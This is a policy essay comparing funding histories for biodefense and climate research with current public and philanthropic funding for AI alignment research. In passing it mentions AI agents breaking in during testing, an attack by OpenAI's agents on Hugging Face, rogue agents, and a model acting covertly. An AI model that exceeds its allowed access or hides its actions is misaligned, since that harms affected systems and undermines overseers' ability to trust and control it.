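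Most of the purchases were for anthrax and smallpox, with mixed results. NIH spent $240 million on scaling up production of a new anthrax vaccine, and BioShield's first big contract, worth $877 million, was for 75 million doses of it. The government cancelled that contract in 2006 after the manufacturer, VaxGen, missed a deadline to start a clinical trial. NIH also spent $120 million on scaling up a safer smallpox vaccine. One version went into the national stockpile and became the main vaccine in the 2022 mpox outbreak, which nobody had planned for.

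BioShield could buy a product only when it was nearly ready, so in 2006 Congress set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for the expensive later stages of development. Congress authorized $1 billion for BARDA through 2009 but had provided only $201 million by 2008, according to Laser Focus World's *Opportunity in the still-formative biodefense plan*. By 2014 the annual budget request for BARDA was $415 million.

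Coronavirus research lost most of its money within a few years of SARS, but biodefense kept its budget. Excluding BioShield, civilian biodefense spending stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013. The spending probably lasted because the first few years had paid for laboratories, agencies and stockpiles that need money every year. Programs that would help in any emergency lost funding. In the 2014 budget request, emergency preparedness funding for state and local health departments was 30 percent below its 2002 level, and funding for the hospital program was 46 percent below its 2006 level.

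Sell and Watson count $78.8 billion of civilian biodefense funding from 2001 to 2014, and classify 82 percent of it as also serving other purposes, such as basic research on infections. That share depends heavily on definitions. They count NIAID's main biodefense research program as multipurpose, but treat the money for scaling up new anthrax and smallpox vaccines as solely for biodefense.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that efforts to keep states and terrorists from acquiring and using biological weapons had received less than 2 percent of federal bioweapons funding since 2001. It also reported that funding for these efforts more than doubled between 2007 and 2009, but from a very low base.

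### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, from more than 750 microbiologists, organized by Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers. The signatories had all served on NIH's review panels for bacterial research or won grants through them, and they objected that NIAID had given priority to research of "high biodefense, but low public health significance", according to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005). Their examples of neglected problems included tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia, according to UCSF (2005). Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 scientists on NIH's staff then made similar criticisms, and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

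Ebright and his colleagues compared NIAID grants from 1996–2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the priority bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants on standard laboratory microbes with no link to biodefense fell by 41 percent, from 490 to 289, and those on other disease-causing microbes fell by 27 percent, from 627 to 457.

NIAID replied that the second period was eight months shorter than the first. Adjusting for that reduces the two falls to about 32 and 16 percent, so the shorter period explains only part of them. NIAID's other statistical objection is stronger, because the letter counted grants from only four review panels, while 30 panels were reviewing bacterial physiology by 2004, nine more than in 2000. Some of the missing grants had probably gone through other panels.

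NIAID's main argument was that the biodefense money was new. Its budget for other research grew by 52 percent between 2000 and 2005, about the same as the rest of NIH. Biodefense money also began paying for some existing grants on anthrax and plague, which freed general funds for other microbes. NIAID added that it had increased tuberculosis research by 105 percent and *Salmonella* research by 270 percent between 2000 and 2004, partly with biodefense money.

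NIAID has the better argument about the money. If NIH had refused the $1.5 billion, another department would have spent it, and none of it would have gone to pneumonia. But NIAID's own table of research project grants shows some of the decline the microbiologists had noticed. Grants outside biodefense peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and fell 6 percent to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. The fall was far smaller than the letter suggests. NIAID attributed it to the rising cost of each grant at a time when its budget had flattened.

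The letter also complained that researchers and institutions were moving into biodefense, a complaint that budget tables can't settle. NIAID saw no problem, because those researchers were still adding to general knowledge about infections. It also pointed out that success rates in 2004 were similar for biodefense applications (25.9 percent) and other applications (23.5 percent). Similar rates are weak evidence that the balance was right, because if researchers move to wherever money is easiest to get, the rates will even out however the funder divides its budget.

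Other critics, such as Mark Wheelis, an expert on biological weapons at the University of California, Davis, thought that people had greatly overestimated the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Wheelis also argued that a large network of new high-security laboratories would do public health more harm than good. NIAID was then paying for two national laboratories and at least 14 regional ones. Concern about laboratories looked more reasonable in 2010, when the Justice Department concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory.

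### Planning for the last attack

The anthrax letters directed attention to deliberate attacks with a short list of microbes. In 2004, the best-funded year for coronavirus research before the pandemic, funders in the G20 countries awarded about $150 million for it, while NIAID alone had $1.6 billion for biodefense. The two sums overlap, because NIAID's biodefense money could support research on more than 50 microbes, including the SARS virus. Some of the research concerned features that many bacteria share. This broad definition of biodefense makes the accounts hard to interpret, but it also made the money more useful for threats other than anthrax.

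An alignment funder could receive a similar offer after an incident. The AI incidents of 2026 were mostly break-ins by AI agents during testing, so politicians might offer a large sum to prevent the next one. The funder would probably be right to accept, since the money might otherwise go to a department with no interest in alignment. Like NIAID, the funder could then define the purpose broadly, to include research on why AI systems exceed their instructions as well as on better barriers around them.

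Funding for biodefense research has become less secure, even though NIAID's total budget is almost level. Researchers who study dangerous microbes can no longer be sure of keeping their grants. On behalf of 40 organizations, the American Society for Microbiology protested the government's suspension of dozens of grants under an executive order on the safety of biological research (*ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, 2025). The health department also cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects run by BARDA.

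### A climate program that both parties wanted

Climate research started more slowly. In 1977, according to a history published by the American Institute of Physics, the Department of Energy was spending $1.5 million a year on the greenhouse effect and asked for as much as $30 million. Growth stopped in 1980, and the Reagan administration, which thought the research unnecessary, then planned deep cuts. Al Gore, then a member of the House of Representatives, helped organize hearings that embarrassed the administration into dropping the worst cuts. By one estimate, it still spent less than $50 million a year on research directly about global warming.

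In the summer of 1988, the United States had record heat, forest fires and a severe drought, which raised alarm about climate change. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told reporters that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Most politicians did not want to restrict fossil fuels, but they could promise more research. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed the Global Change Research Act, which set up a program to coordinate climate research across federal agencies.

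Bush signed it even though his top aides believed that the evidence for warming was shaky and that cutting fossil fuel use would hurt American industry, according to Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush, Part II* (2015). His chief of staff, John Sununu, suppressed discussion of climate throughout the administration. Sununu and the other aides were the main opponents of climate policy, and research was the only climate measure they could accept.

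Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Act, explains in *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (The Honest Broker, 2025) why Congress passed it unanimously. Scientists expected more money, and White House budget officials wanted to oversee spending spread across many agencies. Democrats hoped the findings would lead to action, while Republicans saw the research as a substitute for action.

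### Thirty years of budgets

The program's budget grew by about a quarter from 1989 to 1990, excluding existing NASA spending transferred into it. A National Academies report gives $133.9 million for focused research on global change in 1989, and the figure for 1990 was $664 million. Pennisi reported in *1990 Budget Preserves Healthy Increase For Global Climate Change Research* that NASA had moved almost $500 million of its existing spending into the program.

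Later budgets, in 2023 dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Total | NASA's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.03 billion | 74% |
| 2000 | $2.29 billion | 69% |
| 2010 | $2.67 billion | 51% |
| 2020 | $2.68 billion | 60% |
| 2023 | $4.25 billion | 42% |

Each agency decides what to count, so some of the later growth may also come from relabelling. The National Science Foundation's contribution, for example, rose from $267 million in 2020 to $709 million in 2021. In the 1990s, more than half of the money went to NASA's Mission to Planet Earth, a set of satellites with many purposes besides climate. A panel that reviewed the program in 1998 thought these costly satellites had crowded out other approaches.

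### Assessments and the cuts of 2025

The Act also requires the program to send Congress an assessment of global change and its effects at least every four years. The program has produced five, in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–18 and 2023. After the first, the administration of George W. Bush forbade government scientists to use or refer to it. A federal court later ruled that the delay in producing the second broke the law.

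The main international assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments established in 1988. American officials who doubted the danger supported the panel because they expected its long process to delay demands for action. Officials who worried about the danger expected thorough studies to make action politically unavoidable. Both groups were partly right. The panel's first report, in 1990, contradicted the doubters despite pressure from some governments to weaken it. But in 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to reject any treaty that set no limits on emissions from developing countries.

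In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contract that supplied most of the staff of the program's coordinating office, and it dismissed the people writing the sixth assessment, due in 2027. The program's website was offline by July. Pielke objects that news reports exaggerated the event, because Congress still gives billions of dollars to the agencies that do the research, and an assessment is cheap to produce. He is right about the money, since the office cost $8.1 million in 2020, well under 1 percent of the program. But the office organized the reports that state and local officials use, so cutting it could stop much of the program's useful output.

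In its 2026 budget, the administration also proposed closing the research arm of NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, but Congress refused. As with infectious disease research, Congress has protected yearly budgets better than anyone has protected particular projects.

### The missing research on remedies

In 2007 the National Research Council found that the US Climate Change Science Program was spending only $25 million to $30 million of its $1.7 billion a year, under 2 percent, on the social side of climate change, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *US Climate Change Science Program Making Good Progress Documenting and Understanding Changes*. That money had to cover research on why people use so much energy, how warming affects economies, and the options for cutting emissions or adapting. Two years later a National Academies report called the human dimensions of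 global change the biggest research gap in the program.

Overland and Sovacool, in *The misallocation of climate research funding*, found a similar gap worldwide. They searched 4.3 million research grants from 333 funders for climate terms, using a list of 9 terms and then a list of 89, and averaged the two totals. Between 1990 and 2018 the natural and technical sciences received about $40 billion for climate research, and the social sciences and humanities received $4.6 billion. From a random sample of 1,500 social science grants, they estimated that $393 million went to social science research on ways of reducing climate change, which they give as 5.21 percent of climate research funding and 0.12 percent of all research funding.

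These figures are inconsistent. The $393 million is only about 1 percent of the climate research in Overland and Sovacool's data, and 5.21 percent would be more than $2 billion. The 0.12 percent is based on the larger amount, so the true share may be even smaller. Either way, it is very little for the question they consider most urgent, how to get people to act on what they know. Their data exclude money that universities receive without competing for it, which is common in China, France and Germany.

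Natural science might deserve more money because it needs expensive equipment, but the social science projects in the paper's data are slightly larger on average. The paper also criticizes social scientists, citing a review which found that 29 percent of 4,444 energy studies had no research design, so a larger budget might not have produced much without better methods.

The shortage looks smaller if technology counts as a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Climate Change Funding from FY2008 to FY2014* (2013) puts federal climate funding from 2008 to 2013 at about $77 billion, more than three quarters of it for developing and deploying technology. But much of the money for remedies depended on events that had little to do with the climate. More than a third of the $77 billion came from the 2009 economic stimulus law, which Congress passed because of a recession. Federal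 support for research on alternatives to fossil fuels had peaked in 1980, after the oil crisis, and then fallen sharply.

Pielke and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz go further and argue that the research helped to delay action. Thirteen years after the Act, they concluded that the main winners were the scientists who got the money and the Republicans who preferred research to energy policy. In *Original Sin*, Pielke blames the program's design. Scientists and science administrators built it to predict how the earth system would behave, with no explicit link to what policymakers needed to know, and assumed that policy would follow from the results.

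It is hard to show that research caused the delay. The Clinton administration's proposed energy tax failed in the Senate, where industry and most Republicans opposed it, and it probably would have failed with less climate research too. But the criticism is right that much of this research went to governments that had already decided to wait, so it had little chance of changing what they did.

Alignment researchers have a harder task in one respect, because they have no proven remedy. By 1990 governments knew that burning less coal and oil would slow the warming, even if they didn't know how to persuade people to do it. An alignment program modelled on the 1990 Act would fund better measurements of how AI systems misbehave. Politicians could all support this because measurements don't oblige anyone to act. The program would need a separate budget for methods that make the systems safer.

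It would also need research on why companies might avoid those methods for fear of falling behind, as Dung and Mai expect. Economists and political scientists could study what would change that, but they got less than 2 percent of the American climate program's funding.

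## Public money for alignment research, spent and proposed

The American climate program spent most of its money on measurement, and governments now do something similar with AI. Much of what they call AI safety funding pays for testing AI systems, and only part pays for research on making them behave as people intend. Official budgets rarely separate the two, so any total for alignment research is an estimate.

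### What Britain spends

Britain appears to be the largest public funder. AISI has a budget of £66 million a year. According to an opinion piece in Mint, it is the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, and the government gave it £240 million in 2025. That would cover a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year.

The £66 million pays for more than 100 technical staff, tests of new models before companies release them, advice to ministers, and grants. AISI gives seven examples of its research areas, including alignment, control (overseeing systems that may be somewhat misaligned), cyber attacks, and AI's influence on people's opinions. If AISI divided its money equally among the seven, alignment and control would together get about £19 million a year, but the real division could be quite different.

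ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The programme looks for mathematical ways to guarantee that an AI system stays within safe limits. ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, whose £27 million combines public, philanthropic and company money. Adding the three budgets would therefore count some public money twice and treat some company money as public.

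A rough estimate can leave out the Alignment Project, since AISI and ARIA both pay into it. If ARIA's programme is spread over four years, it comes to about £15 million a year. With AISI's £19 million, British public spending on alignment would be about £34 million ($45 million) a year. The true figure could easily be half or double that. The government plans to spend £86 billion on research and development over its current spending review period, according to a letter published by the UK Parliament. AISI's entire £240 million is about 0.3 percent of that.

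HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an additional £120 million. If the government spreads it over three years, AISI's budget will rise by about 60 percent. The Treasury says the money is for testing new systems, research on AI capabilities and risks, and technical standards, so alignment grants may get only a small part of it.

The increase is part of a package of at least £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The largest part, £165 million, is for protecting against biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit will get a third as much new money as AISI.

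### What the United States spends

AISI's American counterpart is a small Commerce Department office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). It received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years.

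The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. The center mainly tests models and develops standards, so very little of its money is likely to reach alignment researchers at universities.

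The Genesis Mission, a far larger program, uses AI to speed up science. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the federal money comes from existing agencies, including NSF and NASA. None of this should count as alignment funding just because the projects involve AI.

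NSF's spending on alignment is hard to count because its general computer science panels fund some of the work. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million for research on safe machine learning, in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). NSF now has less room for new programs. The White House asked Congress to cut the main science agencies, including NSF, by 31.3 percent for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. In July 2026, members of Congress were asking why nearly $1 billion in NSF grants had not gone out.

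### Other governments and private funders

Canada founded its AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In 2025, the European Commission offered contractors about €9 million to help it assess dangerous AI capabilities and the risk that people lose control of a system. Both sums also cover work other than alignment.

Private funding has grown faster. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited work on topics such as sophisticated misbehavior in language models and ways to make models' reasoning visible, and the funder planned to spend roughly $40 million on it.

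By 2026 a single grant was nearly as large as the whole Alignment Project. Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, runs on $36 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

Stan also reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure covers all causes and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. If 1 percent of it went to alignment research, that would be $400 million a year, several times what all governments seem to spend on the field.

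AI companies may already spend more than that on alignment within their own laboratories, but they don't publish comparable figures.

| Funder | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year | Testing, research and grants on many AI risks |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million in total | Mathematical safety guarantees |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Alignment grants, with public, philanthropic and company money |
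| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Testing and standards |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | AI safety in general |
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 | About $12 million (Transformer's estimate) | Technical alignment and oversight |
| Coefficient Giving, to Redwood Research | $36 million | One organization |

For an assumed burden of harm that AI has already done, the average and elasticity rules gave $3 million and $24 million. The American center's $10 million falls between those figures, but it is less than a twentieth of what either rule gave for expected burden, even at a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

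### A third of AI research budgets

In the best-known proposal, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers wrote that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that safety gets far too little attention, since only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern it. Their list of problems covers alignment, evaluation and society's resilience. Companies would choose their own projects, and public funders would presumably use peer review.

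No government or leading company has adopted the one-third share as a rule. It would greatly change American spending. A third of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion is about $1.7 billion, which falls between the two yearly sums that the expected-burden rules gave for a 1 percent risk, though the $5 billion may cover several years.

None of the ranking methods would give alignment research a fixed share of AI spending. A portfolio rule comes closest, but it would set the share from the returns on each line of research, which are unknown. One reasonable argument for a fixed share is that if capabilities research creates the danger, tying safety funding to it makes protection grow with the risk. This argument applies better to a company building the most advanced models than to a government using AI to study fusion or proteins, because the government's program adds little to the danger.

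A fixed share also gives companies a reason to relabel existing work as safety research. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on AI research, $100 million of it on safety. It could reach a third by spending $900 million more of that budget on safety, or by reclassifying $900 million of work on reliability and customer complaints. An outside auditor would struggle to call the reclassification dishonest, because some of that work does make systems follow instructions.

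### Shares of computing power

Other proposals set aside computing power instead of money. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have called for AI companies to reserve a minimum share of theirs for safety research. Each company would provide the computing power itself, partly by giving customers less service, and its own researchers would choose the experiments unless a regulator stepped in.

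In July 2023 OpenAI voluntarily promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. The team broke up less than a year later, after its leaders left. One of them said the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* later reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Such a promise means little if outsiders can't see how the company uses its chips.

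Gan's model supports a minimum share that starts high and then falls, so a fixed legal minimum would lose part of the benefit of spending early.

### The AI Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for research on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead the program with CAISI and NSF. The administration's reason was that the armed forces can't safely rely on systems whose behavior nobody can predict or explain. The plan did not include a funding amount.

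A funder estimating returns could support military AI research more easily than research on a possible catastrophe, because the armed forces can use the resulting system now. But officials in charge of weapons would have little reason to pay for research on controlling AI more capable than people.

Funding has followed slowly. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to NIST. Other accounts put the starting figure at $10 million. NIST says the increase is meant to speed up AI innovation and help American companies dominate the market. Similarly, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NSF and NIST as a way to make the country more competitive.

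### $20 million or $100 million

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

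A month later, just after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he repeated that the right sum was probably close to $100 million. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the center could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI has also asked for more public money for the center. The center's staff would decide which models and dangers to study with that money.

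Obernolte based his figure on the center's workload, but the average rule can show what risk would justify each sum:

1. Divide the budget by $313 per DALY. That gives about 64,000 DALYs a year for $20 million and 319,000 for $100 million.
2. Divide by the 6.8 million DALYs that correspond to a 1 percent risk over 20 years.
3. The results are risks of about 1 in 10,600 and 1 in 2,100 over 20 years.

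Both are smaller than the median superforecaster's estimate, which works out to about 1 in 1,000. Even a funder with fairly low estimates of the risk could therefore justify spending $100 million, as long as the center's work reduces that risk about as well as average medical research reduces the burden of disease.

Congress may increase the center's budget without passing Obernolte's bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, suggests putting the money into spending laws that the government can't operate without, which are hard for a president to veto. He expects the Democrats to have 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. He doesn't propose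 an amount. He thinks more money for the center would still fall far short of what is needed, which is to slow down AI development.

The committee also voted 29 to 0 to make a shared computing resource for academic researchers permanent. Obernolte worried that without it, only large companies could do advanced AI research. The resource serves all kinds of AI research, so its value for alignment depends on who applies to use it.

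### Accords and regulation

The White House accord that six technology chiefs signed in September 2026 relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Companies choose and pay the auditors. The administration has since given developers until December 31 to hire external auditors.

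*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would go further. SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and MONITOR would require a license before release. All three were still proposals in early December.

Regulation and audits affect the value of alignment research, though they don't fund it. If a regulator can stop a release, a safety test is useful even when the developer would have ignored the result, and demand for better tests grows. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test AI agents even on simple jobs. A test that only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

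| Proposal | Sum or share | Who pays | Who chooses the work | Result by December 2026 | Closest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets | Companies and public funders | Each funder | Not adopted as a rule | Portfolio rule |
| AI Futures Project | Minimum shares of computing power | Companies and their customers | Companies or a regulator | Not law | Gan's model |
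| AI Action Plan, 2025 | None stated | Federal agencies | DARPA, CAISI and NSF | Larger budget request for the center | Returns on research |
| House bill, 2026 | $20 million a year, perhaps $100 million | Taxpayers | The center | Passed in committee | Expected burden |
| White House accord, 2026 | None stated | Companies | Auditors | Deadline of December 31 | Value of information |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER | Regulation, not a research budget | Probably companies, for most of the cost | A new regulator | Proposed | Value of information |

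### Should the companies pay?

The companies create the risk and earn the profits, so it seems fair that they should pay for reducing it. They can also afford to. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about 36 times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. (Credits cost a company less than their face value, since it already has the models.)

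A company has little reason to fund work that might show its next product is too dangerous to sell, or research that protects its competitors as much as itself. But a government could make AI companies pay for such research through a levy, such as the tax on AI chips that Jones has suggested, and let an independent funder choose the projects.

Even with such a levy, someone would still have to decide how much to spend. The objection mainly affects the comparison with other uses of public money. Money from a levy wouldn't come out of diabetes research, so the program would only have to do more good than the companies or their customers would have done with it.

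### The laboratories have the models

A university group can't train a model like the ones it worries about, and often can't examine the internal workings of one. Credits let researchers send questions to a model, but many alignment experiments involve retraining it or studying its internals. For example, researchers needed OpenAI's cooperation for the tests in which its o3 model learned to act covertly less often.

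Public money can buy some of this access. AISI tests models before release, works closely with developers, and has priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. The American center and private evaluators depend more on the companies' goodwill, and a company can limit or end a private evaluator's access. A grant to a group without access might achieve little on its own, so a funder would do better to negotiate access before paying for people.

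Some projects need no access at all. Mathematical work on how training produces misaligned systems takes very little computing power, and researchers can test ways of catching sabotage on small open models, though the results may not hold for larger ones.

### Displacement and capture

Public grants might replace money that companies or philanthropists would have spent. If each $1 million of public money led them to cut their own spending by $600,000, it would add only $400,000 to the field, and the added research would have to do two and a half times as much good per dollar to break even as it would without those cuts.

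Private partners added money to the Alignment Project after its launch, so public funding seems to have attracted private funding. But the partners may have moved that money from other alignment research. British ministers hope for extra private spending elsewhere, and one of their research programmes aims to use £500 million of public money to attract £1.5 billion of private money.

Displacement matters less if private money is unreliable. Stan points out that the philanthropy that funds independent scrutiny of AI companies will increasingly depend on what those companies are worth. If their share prices fell, the groups that check them could lose funding, perhaps just as the companies were cutting their own safety staff. A government budget would at least not fall for the same reason.

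Public funders can lose their independence too. The Associated Press reports that officials at the American center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the center has stopped publishing its findings on AI systems. Some critics fear that the administration will soften the findings to please the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget is less useful if the center doesn't publish its results.

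Grants for outside researchers face a similar threat. The White House budget office has proposed rules that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals win federal money, according to Kovac. Kratsios defends the change as a way to fund bolder ideas. Under these rules, an appointee could reject an alignment proposal with excellent scores because they disliked its subject, or fund a weak one after an alarming incident.

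Industry's support for public testing is harder to interpret. OpenAI wants a better-funded American center, and techUK, which represents British technology companies, had asked for AISI's funding increase. They may value expert testers, or they may prefer a familiar agency to a stricter regulator. A funder can limit companies' influence by publishing results and keeping donors out of decisions on individual grants. The Alignment Project does this only partly.

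### Too few researchers

Favaloro, a grantmaker on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder had given less than it could because it had too few staff to assess grants. It had also looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Governments also have trouble hiring. Kratsios told Congress that the experts the center needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants to bring them in for limited terms.

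The Alignment Project gives some idea of how much more money the field could absorb. AISI shortlisted and then rejected 41 teams whose ideas reviewers had judged worth developing. Funding them at the average grant of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million, a fairly safe increase of two thirds in the project's funding.

A larger budget would fund lower-ranked projects. If AISI spent all of its new £120 million on grants of that size, it would need about 270 projects, more than two and a half times the shortlist. Some of the roughly 700 applicants it rejected at the first stage must have had good ideas they couldn't explain in 500 words, but many probably didn't. A funder with that much money would also have to pay for training, and a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish in about 2031.
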